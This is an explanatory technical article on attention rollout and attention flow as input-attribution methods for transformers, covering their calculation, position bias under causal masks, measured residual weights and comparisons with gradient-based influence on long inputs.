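# Attention rollout and attention flow on very long inputs

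## What attention rollout and attention flow compute

Attention rollout and attention flow estimate how much each part of a transformer's input contributed to its output. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed both methods. They start from attention weights, which are numbers the network already computes while processing its input, and return one score per input token.

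Attention rollout and attention flow address the question of which passages in an input led to a model's answer, for example when someone asks about a long contract or a pile of retrieved documents. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) opens with this question and mentions debugging and auditing among the reasons for asking it. The most direct check is to remove or replace a token, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Checking every token this way in a million-token prompt takes a million extra runs. Rollout and flow need only the run that produced the answer.

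Attention rollout and attention flow compute their scores from attention weights without intervening on the input or the model, so the scores are estimates. Their faithfulness is how well they agree with what happens when someone removes or replaces a token, and only experiments can determine that.

### The attention graph

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Information moves between tokens only in the attention block, as *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Attempts to trace that movement therefore usually begin there.

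The attention block contains several attention heads that work side by side. In each head, the reading token's vector yields a query and every token it may read yields a key. The head compares the query with each key, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive shares that add up to one. Those shares are the attention weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of a head at position i as

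output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_V · W_O

where xⱼ is the vector of token j, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight with which token i reads token j, and the two W matrices are transformations that the head learned in training. So if token 9 reads token 2 with weight 0.4, the head's output at token 9 contains a transformed copy of token 2's vector, scaled by 0.4, plus scaled copies of the others. Arranged with one row per reading token and one column per token it reads, the weights form an attention matrix A, and each row of A sums to one.

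Models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. All entries of A to the right of the diagonal are therefore zero, and the first token puts all its attention weight on itself. Transformers with this mask are called decoders. In an encoder, such as BERT, every token can attend to every other token.

A residual connection carries each token's incoming vector past the attention block unchanged, and the network adds the block's output to it. This matters for tracing because a token's own content still passes upward through a layer where attention adds nothing useful.

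The attention graph has one node per token per layer, plus a bottom row of nodes for the input. A link runs from token j in one row to token i in the next row up whenever i can attend to j, and its weight combines the attention weight with the residual connection. Influence passes along paths that go up one layer at each link.

With the graph in view, it becomes clear why zero attention in one layer doesn't mean zero influence. Suppose that in the top layer the last token of a prompt gives no weight to the first token. It may still read the second token, whose vector already contains material that the second token took from the first one a layer below. Above the bottom layer, a weight on token 2 is a weight on whatever token 2's vector holds by then, and that is a mixture. (Softmax never produces an exact zero for a token that the mask leaves readable. "Zero" here stands for a weight too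 small to matter.)

### The two calculations

Both methods begin by averaging the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, which gives one matrix A per layer whose rows still sum to one. Abnar and Zuidema also describe how to examine a single head by multiplying its matrix by the rollout of all the layers below it, with the heads in those lower layers averaged. Averaging them is safer because the feed-forward block mixes the heads' outputs, so no head's output stays separate as it passes up through the network.

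Next comes the residual connection. Let V stand for the token vectors that enter a layer, and ignore everything the layer does except the attention-weighted mixing. The layer then turns V into V + AV, which equals (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The rows of A + I sum to two. Halving them brings the sum back to one:

Â = ½A + ½I

Attention rollout credits a share λ of each layer's update to attention and the remaining 1 − λ to the residual connection. The original method sets both to one half for every layer of every model, by convention and without measuring how much of the update attention accounts for. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, call this equal split a drawback of rollout, and later work estimates λ from the model instead.

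Attention rollout multiplies the corrected matrices of all L layers, with the top layer on the left:

R = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · … · Â₁

The entry in row i and column j of R is the score of input token j for position i. For a text-generating model, the last row is usually the relevant one, because the network predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. The matrix product computes each score by multiplying the link weights along each path from token j to position i and adding up the results. Abnar and Zuidema justify this by treating each link weight as the proportion of information that passes from one node to the next.

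A random walk gives the same numbers and is perhaps easier to picture. The walk starts at the answer position at the top of the graph and moves down one layer at a time. In each layer, it stays at the same token with probability one half; otherwise it jumps to a token drawn at random according to the attention weights, which may be the same token. The rollout score of an input token is the probability that the walk ends there, so the scores for one position always sum to one.

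Attention flow uses the same graph as rollout but treats each link weight as a capacity, the most that link can carry. The score of an input token is the maximum flow from that token to the answer position, which is the largest amount that can pass when no link exceeds its capacity and every node in between sends on exactly what it receives. A single path can carry only the minimum of its link weights, whereas rollout multiplies them. Overlapping paths share the capacity of their common links, so adding up the minima can overestimate the flow. The method therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm, run separately for each input token.

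Flow scores don't sum to one because the runs are separate. They also have no absolute scale. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) cautions that a flow value is meaningful only in comparison with the values of other tokens in the same layer of the same model.

Both calculations leave out most of the network. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) define rollout as above and note that it omits the value and output projections (the two W matrices of each head), the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors, and the feed-forward blocks. They therefore use rollout to describe how attention spreads material between tokens and do not treat it as a causal explanation of the model's prediction. Neither calculation takes the model's answer into account. If a model completes a sentence with "doctor", the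 scores at that position are the same whether the question is why it chose "doctor" or why it passed over "nurse". The scores are also never negative, so they don't show whether a token pushed the model towards its answer or away from it.

### Three tokens and two layers

A very small decoder shows the whole procedure. It has three tokens and two layers, and in both layers the head-averaged attention matrix has the rows

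(1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

Halving these and adding one half on the diagonal gives the rows of Â:

(1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.3, 0.05, 0.65).

Six paths lead from the input to the third token, which is the answer position. In the table, "1 → 2 → 3" means that information from input token 1 enters the vector of token 2 in the first layer and then the vector of token 3 in the second.

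| Input token | Path | Link weights | Product (rollout) | Minimum (flow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 1 → 3 | 1 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 → 3 → 3 | 0.3 and 0.65 | 0.195 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 → 2 → 3 | 0.75 and 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 → 3 → 3 | 0.05 and 0.65 | 0.0325 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 → 3 → 3 | 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.4225 | 0.65 |

Adding the products for each input token gives the rollout scores (0.5075, 0.07, 0.4225). Adding the minima gives the flow scores (0.65, 0.10, 0.65). Dividing the flow scores by their total, 1.40, gives shares of about 0.46, 0.07 and 0.46.

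The two methods rank the tokens differently even in this toy case. Rollout scores the first token above the third, while flow scores them equally. The weak detour 1 → 2 → 3 adds 0.0125 to the first token's rollout score and 0.05 to its flow score. Rollout multiplies the weights along the path, so every weak link shrinks the contribution, while flow takes the minimum, which depends only on the weakest link.

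Adding the minima gives the maximum flow here because each path has its own middle node, so no two paths from the same token share a link. With a third identical layer, the minima of the six paths from token 1 add up to 1.05, but the maximum flow is only 1.00. The paths 1 → 1 → 2 → 3 and 1 → 2 → 2 → 3 both end on the link from token 2 to token 3, which has a total capacity of 0.05.

On the same graph, rollout and flow can also measure influence without direct attention. If the last row of A is (0, 0.7, 0.3) in both layers, the third token never attends directly to the first. The only remaining path from token 1 to token 3 goes through token 2, with link weights 0.25 and 0.35. Rollout still gives the first token 0.0875, and flow gives it 0.25.

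### The tests of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods mainly on a small encoder with 6 layers and 8 heads, which they trained to predict whether the missing verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. The input was a single sentence cut off just before the verb. For "the key to the cabinets", the right answer is singular because the verb must agree with "key", and "cabinets" is a distractor. The task is a suitable test because people can tell in advance which word should matter. The model answered correctly 96% of the time. Its classifier used the final vector of an extra token, CLS, so the scores to check were those for the CLS position.

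They needed something to check the scores against. Their main yardstick was blank-out: replace the input tokens one at a time with a placeholder for unknown words, and record how much the predicted probability of the correct class changes. They then compared the ranking of the tokens by blank-out with the ranking by attention, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Without ties, the formula is

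ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tokens and d is the difference between a token's two ranks. In the three-token example, rollout ranks the tokens 1, 3, 2. If blank-out ranked them 2, 3, 1, the squared differences would add up to 2 and ρ would be 0.5. Only order counts in this measure. A score that puts the tokens in the right order but gets every magnitude wrong still earns a 1.

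Over 2,000 test sentences, the average correlations with blank-out came out as follows, for scores computed at each layer.

| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods scored far higher than raw attention, at 0.71 and 0.70 against 0.29. This result was the main evidence for the two methods, and it is consistent with the idea that vectors high in the network mix information from many tokens. In the examples the paper plots, raw attention from CLS was close to uniform above the third layer.

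But CLS's raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing took place, already reached 0.69, about as high as rollout did with all six layers. On this evidence, the benefit of rollout is that it protects against picking a bad layer. Flow had a clearer advantage on the second measure, input gradients (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's input vector). It scored 0.61 in the last layer, against 0.54 for rollout, 0.46 for raw attention in the same layer and 0.53 for raw attention in the first. The correlations also varied a lot from sentence to sentence, with a spread of 0.22 to 0.24 around the blank-out averages for rollout and flow in the last layer.

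The individual examples give mixed results. In a sentence the model classified correctly, both methods gave high scores to the subject, "article", and to the distracting plural, "systems". In a sentence the model got wrong, both gave a high score to a plural noun that wasn't the subject, which is a plausible reason for the mistake.

The results were far weaker on a model that Abnar and Zuidema hadn't trained for the purpose. They used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and compared the scores with input gradients on 100 samples. In the last layer the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, each with a spread of about 0.2. Abnar and Zuidema fairly describe rollout and flow as slightly better than raw attention here, but even flow's scores are only weakly related to the gradient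 ranking. They report no blank-out test for this model, so it isn't clear how much of the mismatch is due to the attention scores and how much to the gradients.

### The warning about causal masks

None of these models had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema note this at the end of their paper and add that in a decoder both methods will favour the first tokens of the input, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. They advise first normalising by the "receptive field of attention", that is, correcting for how many positions can attend to each token, but they don't give a formula.

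The bias appears even when attention is uniform. If every token in the three-token decoder spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The last token then attends equally to the first and second in both layers, but rollout gives the three tokens scores of (0.32, 0.24, 0.44) and flow gives them (0.50, 0.33, 0.67). For flow, the whole gap between the first and second tokens comes from the first token's one extra path to the top, which goes through the second. For rollout, that path accounts for half the gap. The other half arises because the first token can attend only to itself, so its link to itself in the first layer has weight 1, while the second token's has weight 0.75. A pattern like this, which comes from the tokens' positions rather than from what the model used, is a position artifact.

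In this example, three positions can attend to the first token, two to the second, and one to the third. Dividing the flow scores by those counts gives (0.17, 0.17, 0.67). The first two tokens are now level, and the third stays ahead because the residual connection carries its own content directly up the layers. The same division for rollout gives (0.11, 0.12, 0.44), which brings the first two tokens close to level but slightly overcorrects. On a prompt of a million tokens, the counts run from one million for the first token to one for the last, so the choice of correction greatly affects the scores.

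Depth makes the correction harder to choose, because the number of paths from a token grows much faster than the number of positions that can attend to it. In a 28-layer decoder, Jin and colleagues count 28 paths to the answer position from the token just before it and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back, while the number of positions that can attend to each token rises only from 2 to 101. The path counts overstate the tilt in the actual scores because real links differ in weight, but they make it doubtful that dividing by the number of attending positions would be enough for rollout. Wu and colleagues attribute the pull towards the start to the same cause, since early tokens act on later ones both directly and through every token in between. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows for rollout that the residual connection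 counteracts this pull and keeps some of the score near the answer.

Metzger and colleagues gave a normalisation when they extended attention flow to decoders. They sensibly require that if every link has the same capacity c, every input token should score exactly c, whatever its position. For input token m and predicted token n in a sequence of O tokens, their printed divisor is 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, which simplifies to 1 + O − n. This is the same for every input token, so dividing by it can't change the order of the scores. The formula may be a misprint, since a divisor of n − m would meet the requirement in any model with at least two layers.

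Their own results also show the bias. The first token contributed most to the total flow whatever the input was, both in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in a second decoder trained on Reddit conversations. The flow did shift noticeably towards "profession" when GPT-2 predicted "doctor" after the prompt "My name is John, my profession is". Path counting may not be the only cause of the bias. In many decoders the first token is an attention sink, which means it receives much attention although it carries little content, and correcting for the number of tokens that can attend to it would not remove that effect.

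Jin and colleagues have since measured how far the warning holds in recent decoders. They tested only the original, unnormalised methods, on prompts of at most 307 tokens. In three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the scored tokens in exact order from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Across all four models tested, the average rank correlation between a token's rollout score and its closeness to the answer ranged from −0.91 to −0.54, where −1 would mean that the score falls steadily from the first token to the last. The tokens whose replacement changed the answer showed almost no such pattern.

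## Setting the residual weight, and when rollout collapses onto the first tokens

How far rollout tilts towards the start of the input depends heavily on the attention share λ, which the original method fixes at one half. With λ left open, the corrected matrix of layer t is

Â_t = (1 − λ_t)·I + λ_t·A_t

In the random-walk picture, the walk follows an attention link with probability λ_t in layer t and otherwise stays at its token. Under a causal mask, no attention link leads to a later token, so each hop moves the walk back or leaves it in place. In a 32-layer model, the walk makes 32 hops at λ = 1, 16 on average at λ = ½, and about 3 at λ = 0.1. A λ that is too high therefore pushes the scores towards the first tokens, however the model used them. In the extreme case, the scores collapse, and nearly all of the rollout mass ends up on the first token or first few tokens.

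Setting λ = 1 ignores the residual connection. Some theoretical work does this to simplify the mathematics. Instead of using 1 or the original ½, one can measure λ in each layer of the model.

### Measuring λ

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measure λ from the sizes of the two things that a layer adds together. (This is an earlier title of *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, mentioned above.) Let r stand for what the residual connection carries past the attention block, a for what the attention block adds to it, and ‖ ‖ for the size of a vector or matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula in the current version of the paper is

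λ = (‖r + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖r‖) / (2·‖r + a‖)

The formula for λ averages two measures of how much a contributes to the size of r + a, then divides by ‖r + a‖. The first measure is ‖a‖, the size of a alone, and the second is ‖r + a‖ − ‖r‖, the change in size when a is added to r. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, likewise averages over the orders in which contributors could join, and the paper calls this λ the norm-Shapley coefficient. It always lies between 0 and 1.

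Suppose r has size 10 and a has size 2. If they point in the same direction, the sum has size 12 and λ is 0.17. If they are at right angles, the sum has size 10.2 and λ is 0.11. If they point in opposite directions, the sum has size 8 and λ is 0. The first version of the paper used a simpler formula, ‖a‖ / (‖r‖ + ‖a‖), which gives 0.17 in all three cases because it doesn't depend on direction. In the experiments below, the choice of formula makes a practical difference.

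Herasimchyk and colleagues compute each layer's λ for every text in a corpus and average the results, so all tokens in a layer share one value. The size of a already reflects the normalisation steps and the value and output projections, so λ includes their overall effect on the strength of the attention block, but not their effect on individual tokens. The feed-forward block has no term of its own. With the simpler formula, on texts of 2,048 tokens, attention's share fell with depth in most of the five models they measured, a pattern that a λ held constant across layers can't capture.

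Measuring λ on a long input takes only one run and the sizes of vectors that the model computes anyway, and the compute needed grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. λ is worth measuring on the prompt being studied, because a value from texts of a few hundred tokens may not hold for a million.

### Attention without the residual connection

Wu and colleagues study the λ = 1 case in networks that consist only of attention layers, with one head per layer and no residual connections. λ = 1 is exact for such a network, because each token's vector is a mixture of transformed input vectors whose proportions are the entries of the product of the attention matrices. They prove that under a causal mask, the proportion from the first token approaches 1 for every reading token as depth grows, while the proportion from every other token shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

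Rollout collapses onto the first token because a random walk that reaches it never leaves, since that token attends only to itself. If the walk's chance of moving there stays above a fixed minimum, ε, in every layer, the probability that it has arrived approaches 1 as layers are added. To guarantee this minimum, Wu and colleagues assume that the query and key matrices, and the products of the value matrices, stay bounded in size. Token vectors then can't grow so large that softmax pushes some attention weights towards zero.

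The limit theorem also covers two other masks. One is a sliding window, where each token can attend only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it. The proportions still converge on the first token of the whole input, but the rate depends on how many layers information needs to travel from the first token to the last. With N tokens, that number is (N − 1)/(w − 1), rounded up. For a million tokens and a window of 4,096, it is 245. In an 80-layer model with that window in every layer, no path connects the first token to the last, so the first token's rollout score is exactly zero. The theorem still holds for such a model, but it describes what happens at depths greater than anyone builds.

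With a prefix mask, the first K tokens can all attend to one another, and every later token can attend to them. The proportions then converge on the K prefix tokens as a group, and each keeps a share that doesn't vanish. The mass therefore collects at positions from which information can reach every other token, and under a causal mask the first token is the only such position.

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight item-label pairs, an input of 17 vectors. Although the right item appeared equally often at every position in the training data, the networks favoured earlier items with every positional encoding tested, and deeper networks did so more strongly. So in networks without residual connections, rollout's tilt towards the start corresponds to a bias in their behaviour. Today's large decoders have residual connections, and Herasimchyk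 and colleagues point out that complete collapse doesn't occur in them even at considerable depth.

### When the residual connection prevents collapse

Herasimchyk and colleagues extend the theorem to layers with any λ between 0 and 1. Under the same assumptions about the weight matrices, the outcome at infinite depth depends on the sum of all the λ's, which one can call the total mixing:

- If λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + … grows without limit, rollout collapses onto the first token.
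- If the sum stays finite, it doesn't.

Both halves follow from short calculations. In layer t, at least a share ε·λ_t of the mass that is still elsewhere moves to the first token, and none of it comes back. After T layers, the mass outside the first token is therefore at most

(1 − ελ₁)·(1 − ελ₂)· … ·(1 − ελ_T) ≤ exp(−ε·(λ₁ + … + λ_T))

which goes to zero if the total mixing grows without limit. Conversely, the walk never leaves the answer position with probability at least (1 − λ₁)·(1 − λ₂)· … ·(1 − λ_T). This product stays above zero if the total mixing is finite and no single λ equals 1.

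A fixed λ of ½ adds ½ to the sum with every layer, so it leads to collapse just as λ = 1 does, only more slowly. Even a fixed λ of 0.01 eventually leads to collapse. Including the residual connection, as the original method does, therefore doesn't prevent it.

The first half fails without the minimum ε. The paper gives a two-token example with λ = 1 throughout, in which the second token gives the first a weight of ¼ in the first layer, and this weight halves with each further layer. The total mixing is infinite, but the second token still keeps about 58% of its own mass however many layers are added. Collapse depends on how much mass attention moves to the first token, and λ is only one factor in that.

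The theorem applies only in the limit of infinitely many layers, so we can't use it to sort real models into those that collapse and those that don't. The schedule λ_t = 1/(t + 1) leads to collapse in the limit but adds up to only 4.0 after 80 layers. A schedule that holds λ at 0.1 for 80 layers and at zero in any layers after that never collapses, yet it adds up to 8. For a model of 32 to 80 layers, the useful quantity is the total mixing, the sum of λ_t over its layers, which is 16 to 40 at λ = ½ and 3.2 to 8 at λ = 0.1.

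The theorem's guaranteed rate of collapse is too slow to be useful at a million tokens. The theorem fixes the number of tokens and lets the depth grow, whereas long-context work fixes the depth and lets the number of tokens grow. A token that attends to a million others gives each a millionth of its attention on average, so ε, the minimum weight that holds for every link, is at most 0.000001. With that ε, even λ = 1 over 80 layers guarantees the first token only 0.008% of the mass, though its actual share may be far higher.

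Two of the paper's other results hold at any depth, provided that later tokens direct their attention no further towards the start than earlier tokens do. Under this condition, adding a layer or raising λ in any layer can only increase the share of rollout mass held by the first k tokens, for every k. Herasimchyk and colleagues checked the condition on attention averaged over many texts and found violations in at most one in a million comparisons. Attention in a single prompt can easily break it, for instance when the final token attends to a fact that the tokens just before it gave little attention.

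Depth moves mass to the start and the residual connection keeps some at the end, so scores are often U-shaped, high at both ends and low in the middle. This shape isn't guaranteed. The current version of the paper includes a three-token matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.01, 0.99, 0) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). Spreading a total mixing of 2 over very many layers that each mix only slightly gives scores of about (0.02, 0.84, 0.14), with the peak in the middle.

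### How much a longer input delays the collapse

Three simple attention patterns give three different answers.

If token 1 is an attention sink that receives half of every token's attention in every layer, each layer moves λ/2 of the remaining mass to it. After T layers, token 1 holds 1 − (1 − λ/2)^T of the mass, ignoring mass that arrives by other routes. This formula doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so the scores collapse as fast on a million tokens as on a thousand.

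| λ in every layer | Mass on token 1 after 32 layers | After 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| ½ | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 98% |

At λ = ½ and 32 layers, the tokens outside the attention sink together receive 0.01% of the score. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises their share to 19%, but in an 80-layer model the same λ leaves them only 2%. A realistic λ therefore doesn't protect rollout from a strong sink. First tokens attract attention largely for reasons unrelated to their content, so the fix has to be in the weights assigned to the attention links.

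The same reasoning gives a quick check to run before trusting a set of scores. The check multiplies each layer's λ by the smallest share of attention that any token in that layer gives to token 1. If these products add up to S, token 1 holds at least 1 − exp(−S) of the rollout mass, so at S = 3 it holds at least 95%.

If there is no sink and every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, a hop from position n is equally likely to land on any position from 1 to n. On average, each hop lowers the natural logarithm of the position by about 1, so the walk needs about 14 hops to reach the start from position 1,000,000 (logarithm 13.8) and about 7 from position 1,000 (logarithm 6.9). Because positions are whole numbers, the exact averages are slightly higher, at 15.4 and 8.5 (the formula is 2 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(n − 1)).

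Making the input a thousand times longer thus delays this kind of collapse by only about seven hops, or 14 layers at λ = ½. The delay grows logarithmically with length. In a 32-layer model with λ = ½, about 97% of the mass from position 1,000 reaches token 1, as does about 60% from position 1,000,000. With λ = 0.1, the walk makes only about three hops, and well under 1% of the mass from position 1,000,000 reaches token 1.

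Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, solves this case exactly, with uniform attention and the same λ in every layer. It is a special case of the rollout with measured λ, and since its λ is constant, it too collapses at infinite depth. For long inputs, write x for a token's position as a fraction of the input length. A walk that makes exactly k hops lands at x with density

(ln(1/x))^(k−1) / (k − 1)!

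and the rollout profile averages these densities over the possible numbers of hops. The last token gets an additional (1 − λ)^T from walks that never hop.

This formula shows how much the scores depend on λ. With λ = 0.1, a token exactly halfway through the input of a 24-layer model receives 0.46 of the score it would get if all tokens scored equally. With λ = ½, it receives 0.0001 of that score, and the extra score on the last token falls from 8% to 0.000006%. From the same attention weights, someone using the conventional ½ would conclude that the model had ignored the middle of the prompt, while someone using 0.1 would not. Chowdhury describes the middle as a dead zone whose score shrinks factorially with depth. That fits λ = 1, but at λ = 0.1 his formula gives the middle nearly half of an even share.

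Chowdhury also compared the formula with an untrained network, a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random weights, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. He measured how strongly the last token's final vector responds to a small change in each input vector. The formula's ranking of the positions almost matched their ranking by measured influence, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Switching off the network's positional encoding hardly changed the measured profile. The tokens at the start and end of the input had the most influence even though the network had learned nothing about language, so a U-shaped profile is not evidence that those passages were useful to a trained model.

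In the trained version of the same network, the average over 200 sequences of 2,048 tokens was still U-shaped, but training had added sharp spikes, which uniform attention can't produce. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes appeared where one excerpt ended and the next began.

The third pattern is attention that fades with distance. ALiBi, a positional encoding used in several open models, subtracts a penalty from each attention score before softmax, in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Wu and colleagues show that in an attention-only network with a penalty of m per token, the rollout score peaks about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens before the answer, where t is roughly the number of layers. If nothing else influences attention, the average hop is 1/(eᵐ − 1) tokens long. With m = 1/256 and 32 layers, the peak lies about 8,000 tokens back, however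 long the input is. Reaching the start of an input ten times as long takes roughly ten times as many hops, so the number of layers needed for collapse grows in proportion to input length, not just logarithmically. On a million tokens, rollout scores from such a model would fail in the opposite way, by concentrating on the last few thousand tokens.

Real attention mixes these three patterns. Whether rollout collapses on a long prompt probably depends most on how much attention the first token receives, because a sink is the only one of the three whose effect doesn't weaken as the prompt gets longer.

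### The comparison with measured influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the three choices of λ on ten open models. Five (Falcon-RW-7B, two MPT models and two BLOOM models) use ALiBi. The other five (three Qwen2.5 models, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B) use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The texts came from Wikipedia and two collections of filtered web pages, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. In the main experiment, each text was 256 tokens long.

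They used gradient influence as the benchmark, which builds on input gradients like those in the 2020 tests. For each text, they computed the gradients of the probability of the model's predicted next token. They averaged the sizes of these gradients at each position over a corpus, then scaled the averages to sum to one, like a rollout profile.

To compare the two profiles, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move mass along the input to turn one profile into the other. If F_p(k) is the share of profile p that lies on the first k tokens, and F_q(k) is the same for profile q, the normalised distance over n tokens is

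W(p, q) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σₖ |F_p(k) − F_q(k)|

with k running from 1 to n − 1. It is 0 for identical profiles and 1 if one has all its mass on the first token and the other has all of it on the last. A distance of 0.1 means that the mass has to move by a tenth of the input length on average. Unlike Spearman's correlation, this measure takes account of the size of the scores.

Across the ten models and three corpora, the mean distance from gradient influence was 0.62 at λ = 1, 0.60 at λ = ½ and 0.09 with measured λ. The conventional ½ was hardly better than 1, which leaves out the residual connection. In BLOOM-176B, which has 70 layers, λ = ½ and λ = 1 gave the same distance to two decimals on every corpus. The measured λ came closest to gradient influence in all 30 combinations of model and corpus.

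Some of that gap reflects how badly a collapsed profile scores. If all the rollout mass sits on token 1, its distance to another profile equals that profile's average position as a fraction of the input. A distance of 0.62 therefore means that the measured influence has an average position roughly 62% of the way through the text. A flat profile's average position is 50%, so it would be at least about 0.12 away, and probably further because the measured profiles tend to be high at both ends. Measured λ does better than that minimum, but the improvement is much smaller than the drop from 0.60 to 0.09.

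The choice of formula for λ made a large difference. On FineWeb-Edu at 256 tokens, the simpler formula from the first version gave a mean distance of 0.24, against 0.10 for norm-Shapley. The improvement came mainly from the RoPE models, where the simpler formula gave 0.24 to 0.48. Three of the five ALiBi models did better with the simpler formula. Herasimchyk and colleagues fit no parameter to the influence profiles, but choosing between reasonable formulas still adds flexibility, and a new model family could favour a different one.

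They repeated the comparison on Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens. They also repeated it on FineWeb-Edu texts of 256 tokens, using blank-out (setting a token's input vector to zero) instead of gradients.

| Comparison | λ = 1 | λ = ½ | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient influence, 256 tokens, mean of all models and corpora | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Blank-out, 256 tokens, mean of ten models | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
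| Gradient influence, 2,048 tokens: BLOOM-7B1 (30 layers) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| MPT-7B (32 layers) | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-RW-7B (36 layers) | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| MPT-30B (48 layers) | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| BLOOM-176B (70 layers) | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Five RoPE models, range | 0.67–0.76 | 0.55–0.74 | 0.04–0.12 |

The blank-out result makes it unlikely that the agreement is an artifact of using gradients. Blank-out and gradient influence differed by 0.06 on average, so a distance of 0.10 isn't much larger than the disagreement between two accepted measures of influence. Qwen2.5-72B did worse than average, at 0.20.

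At 2,048 tokens, λ = ½ came close to measured λ in the three shallower ALiBi models. In BLOOM-7B1 the distances were 0.15 and 0.14. This happens because attention fades with distance. With the standard ALiBi penalties for 32 heads, a hop covers about 50 tokens on average, so the 16 hops of a 32-layer model at λ = ½ cover about 800. That is more than enough to cross 256 tokens but less than half of 2,048. The good result at λ = ½ is a coincidence of depth, hop length and input length, and there's no reason to expect it at other lengths. In the deeper ALiBi models and all the RoPE models, λ = ½ was still far off.

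### From an average profile to a single prompt

Both halves of the experiment replaced the model's own attention weights, which rollout ordinarily uses. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues set the contribution of content to zero and computed attention from the causal mask and the distance penalties alone, so the resulting profile depends on the text only through the measured λ. For the RoPE models, they used scores, averaged over a corpus, for how much each token's transformed vector contributes to the attention block's output. These scores can be low for an attention sink whose vector adds little. The RoPE results therefore don't show that a measured λ is enough to fix rollout with raw attention weights, and the sink example above suggests that it often isn't.

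Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested whether rollout could predict the effect of changing a model. In six of the models, they multiplied the output of every attention block by 0.8 or 1.2 and left the residual connection unchanged. The formula for λ predicts how the attention share changes, and rollout then predicts how influence should shift between the first 26 and the last 26 positions, each about a tenth of a 256-token input. They made the predictions from measurements on the unmodified models and then measured gradient influence on 1,024 prompts per model. Across the six models, two multipliers and two ends of the input, all 24 changes were in the predicted direction, though four were too small to distinguish from zero.

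The predictions were less accurate about size than direction. Scaling attention by 0.8 in MPT-7B was predicted to raise the share of the last 26 positions by 8.92 percentage points, but it raised it by 1.61. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to later layers, because the prediction holds their attention fixed although it changes when their input vectors change. Predicting the direction correctly is a modest achievement, because any model in which attention carries influence backwards would do so. But the test shows that λ corresponds to something researchers can manipulate in the network, which no one had shown for the conventional weight of one half.

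Measured λ reproduces an average over many texts, and averaging removes the information needed to trace an answer. If a hundred prompts each contain one decisive sentence, at a different position in each prompt, then influence averaged over all the prompts is spread evenly across positions. A method that gave every token the same score in every prompt would match that average perfectly but never find a decisive sentence. The content-free profiles for the ALiBi models are an example of this, since they distinguish tokens only by position.

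Even when rollout's position pattern matches the average well, it can hide the token that mattered in a single prompt. Gradient influence was higher near the ends of these texts, so part of rollout's pattern reflects how the models respond on average. But the decisive tokens in Jin and colleagues' short prompts followed almost no position pattern, so a score with the right average profile would rank many of them too low simply because they were in the middle.

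## Choosing link weights: attention, value vectors or gradients

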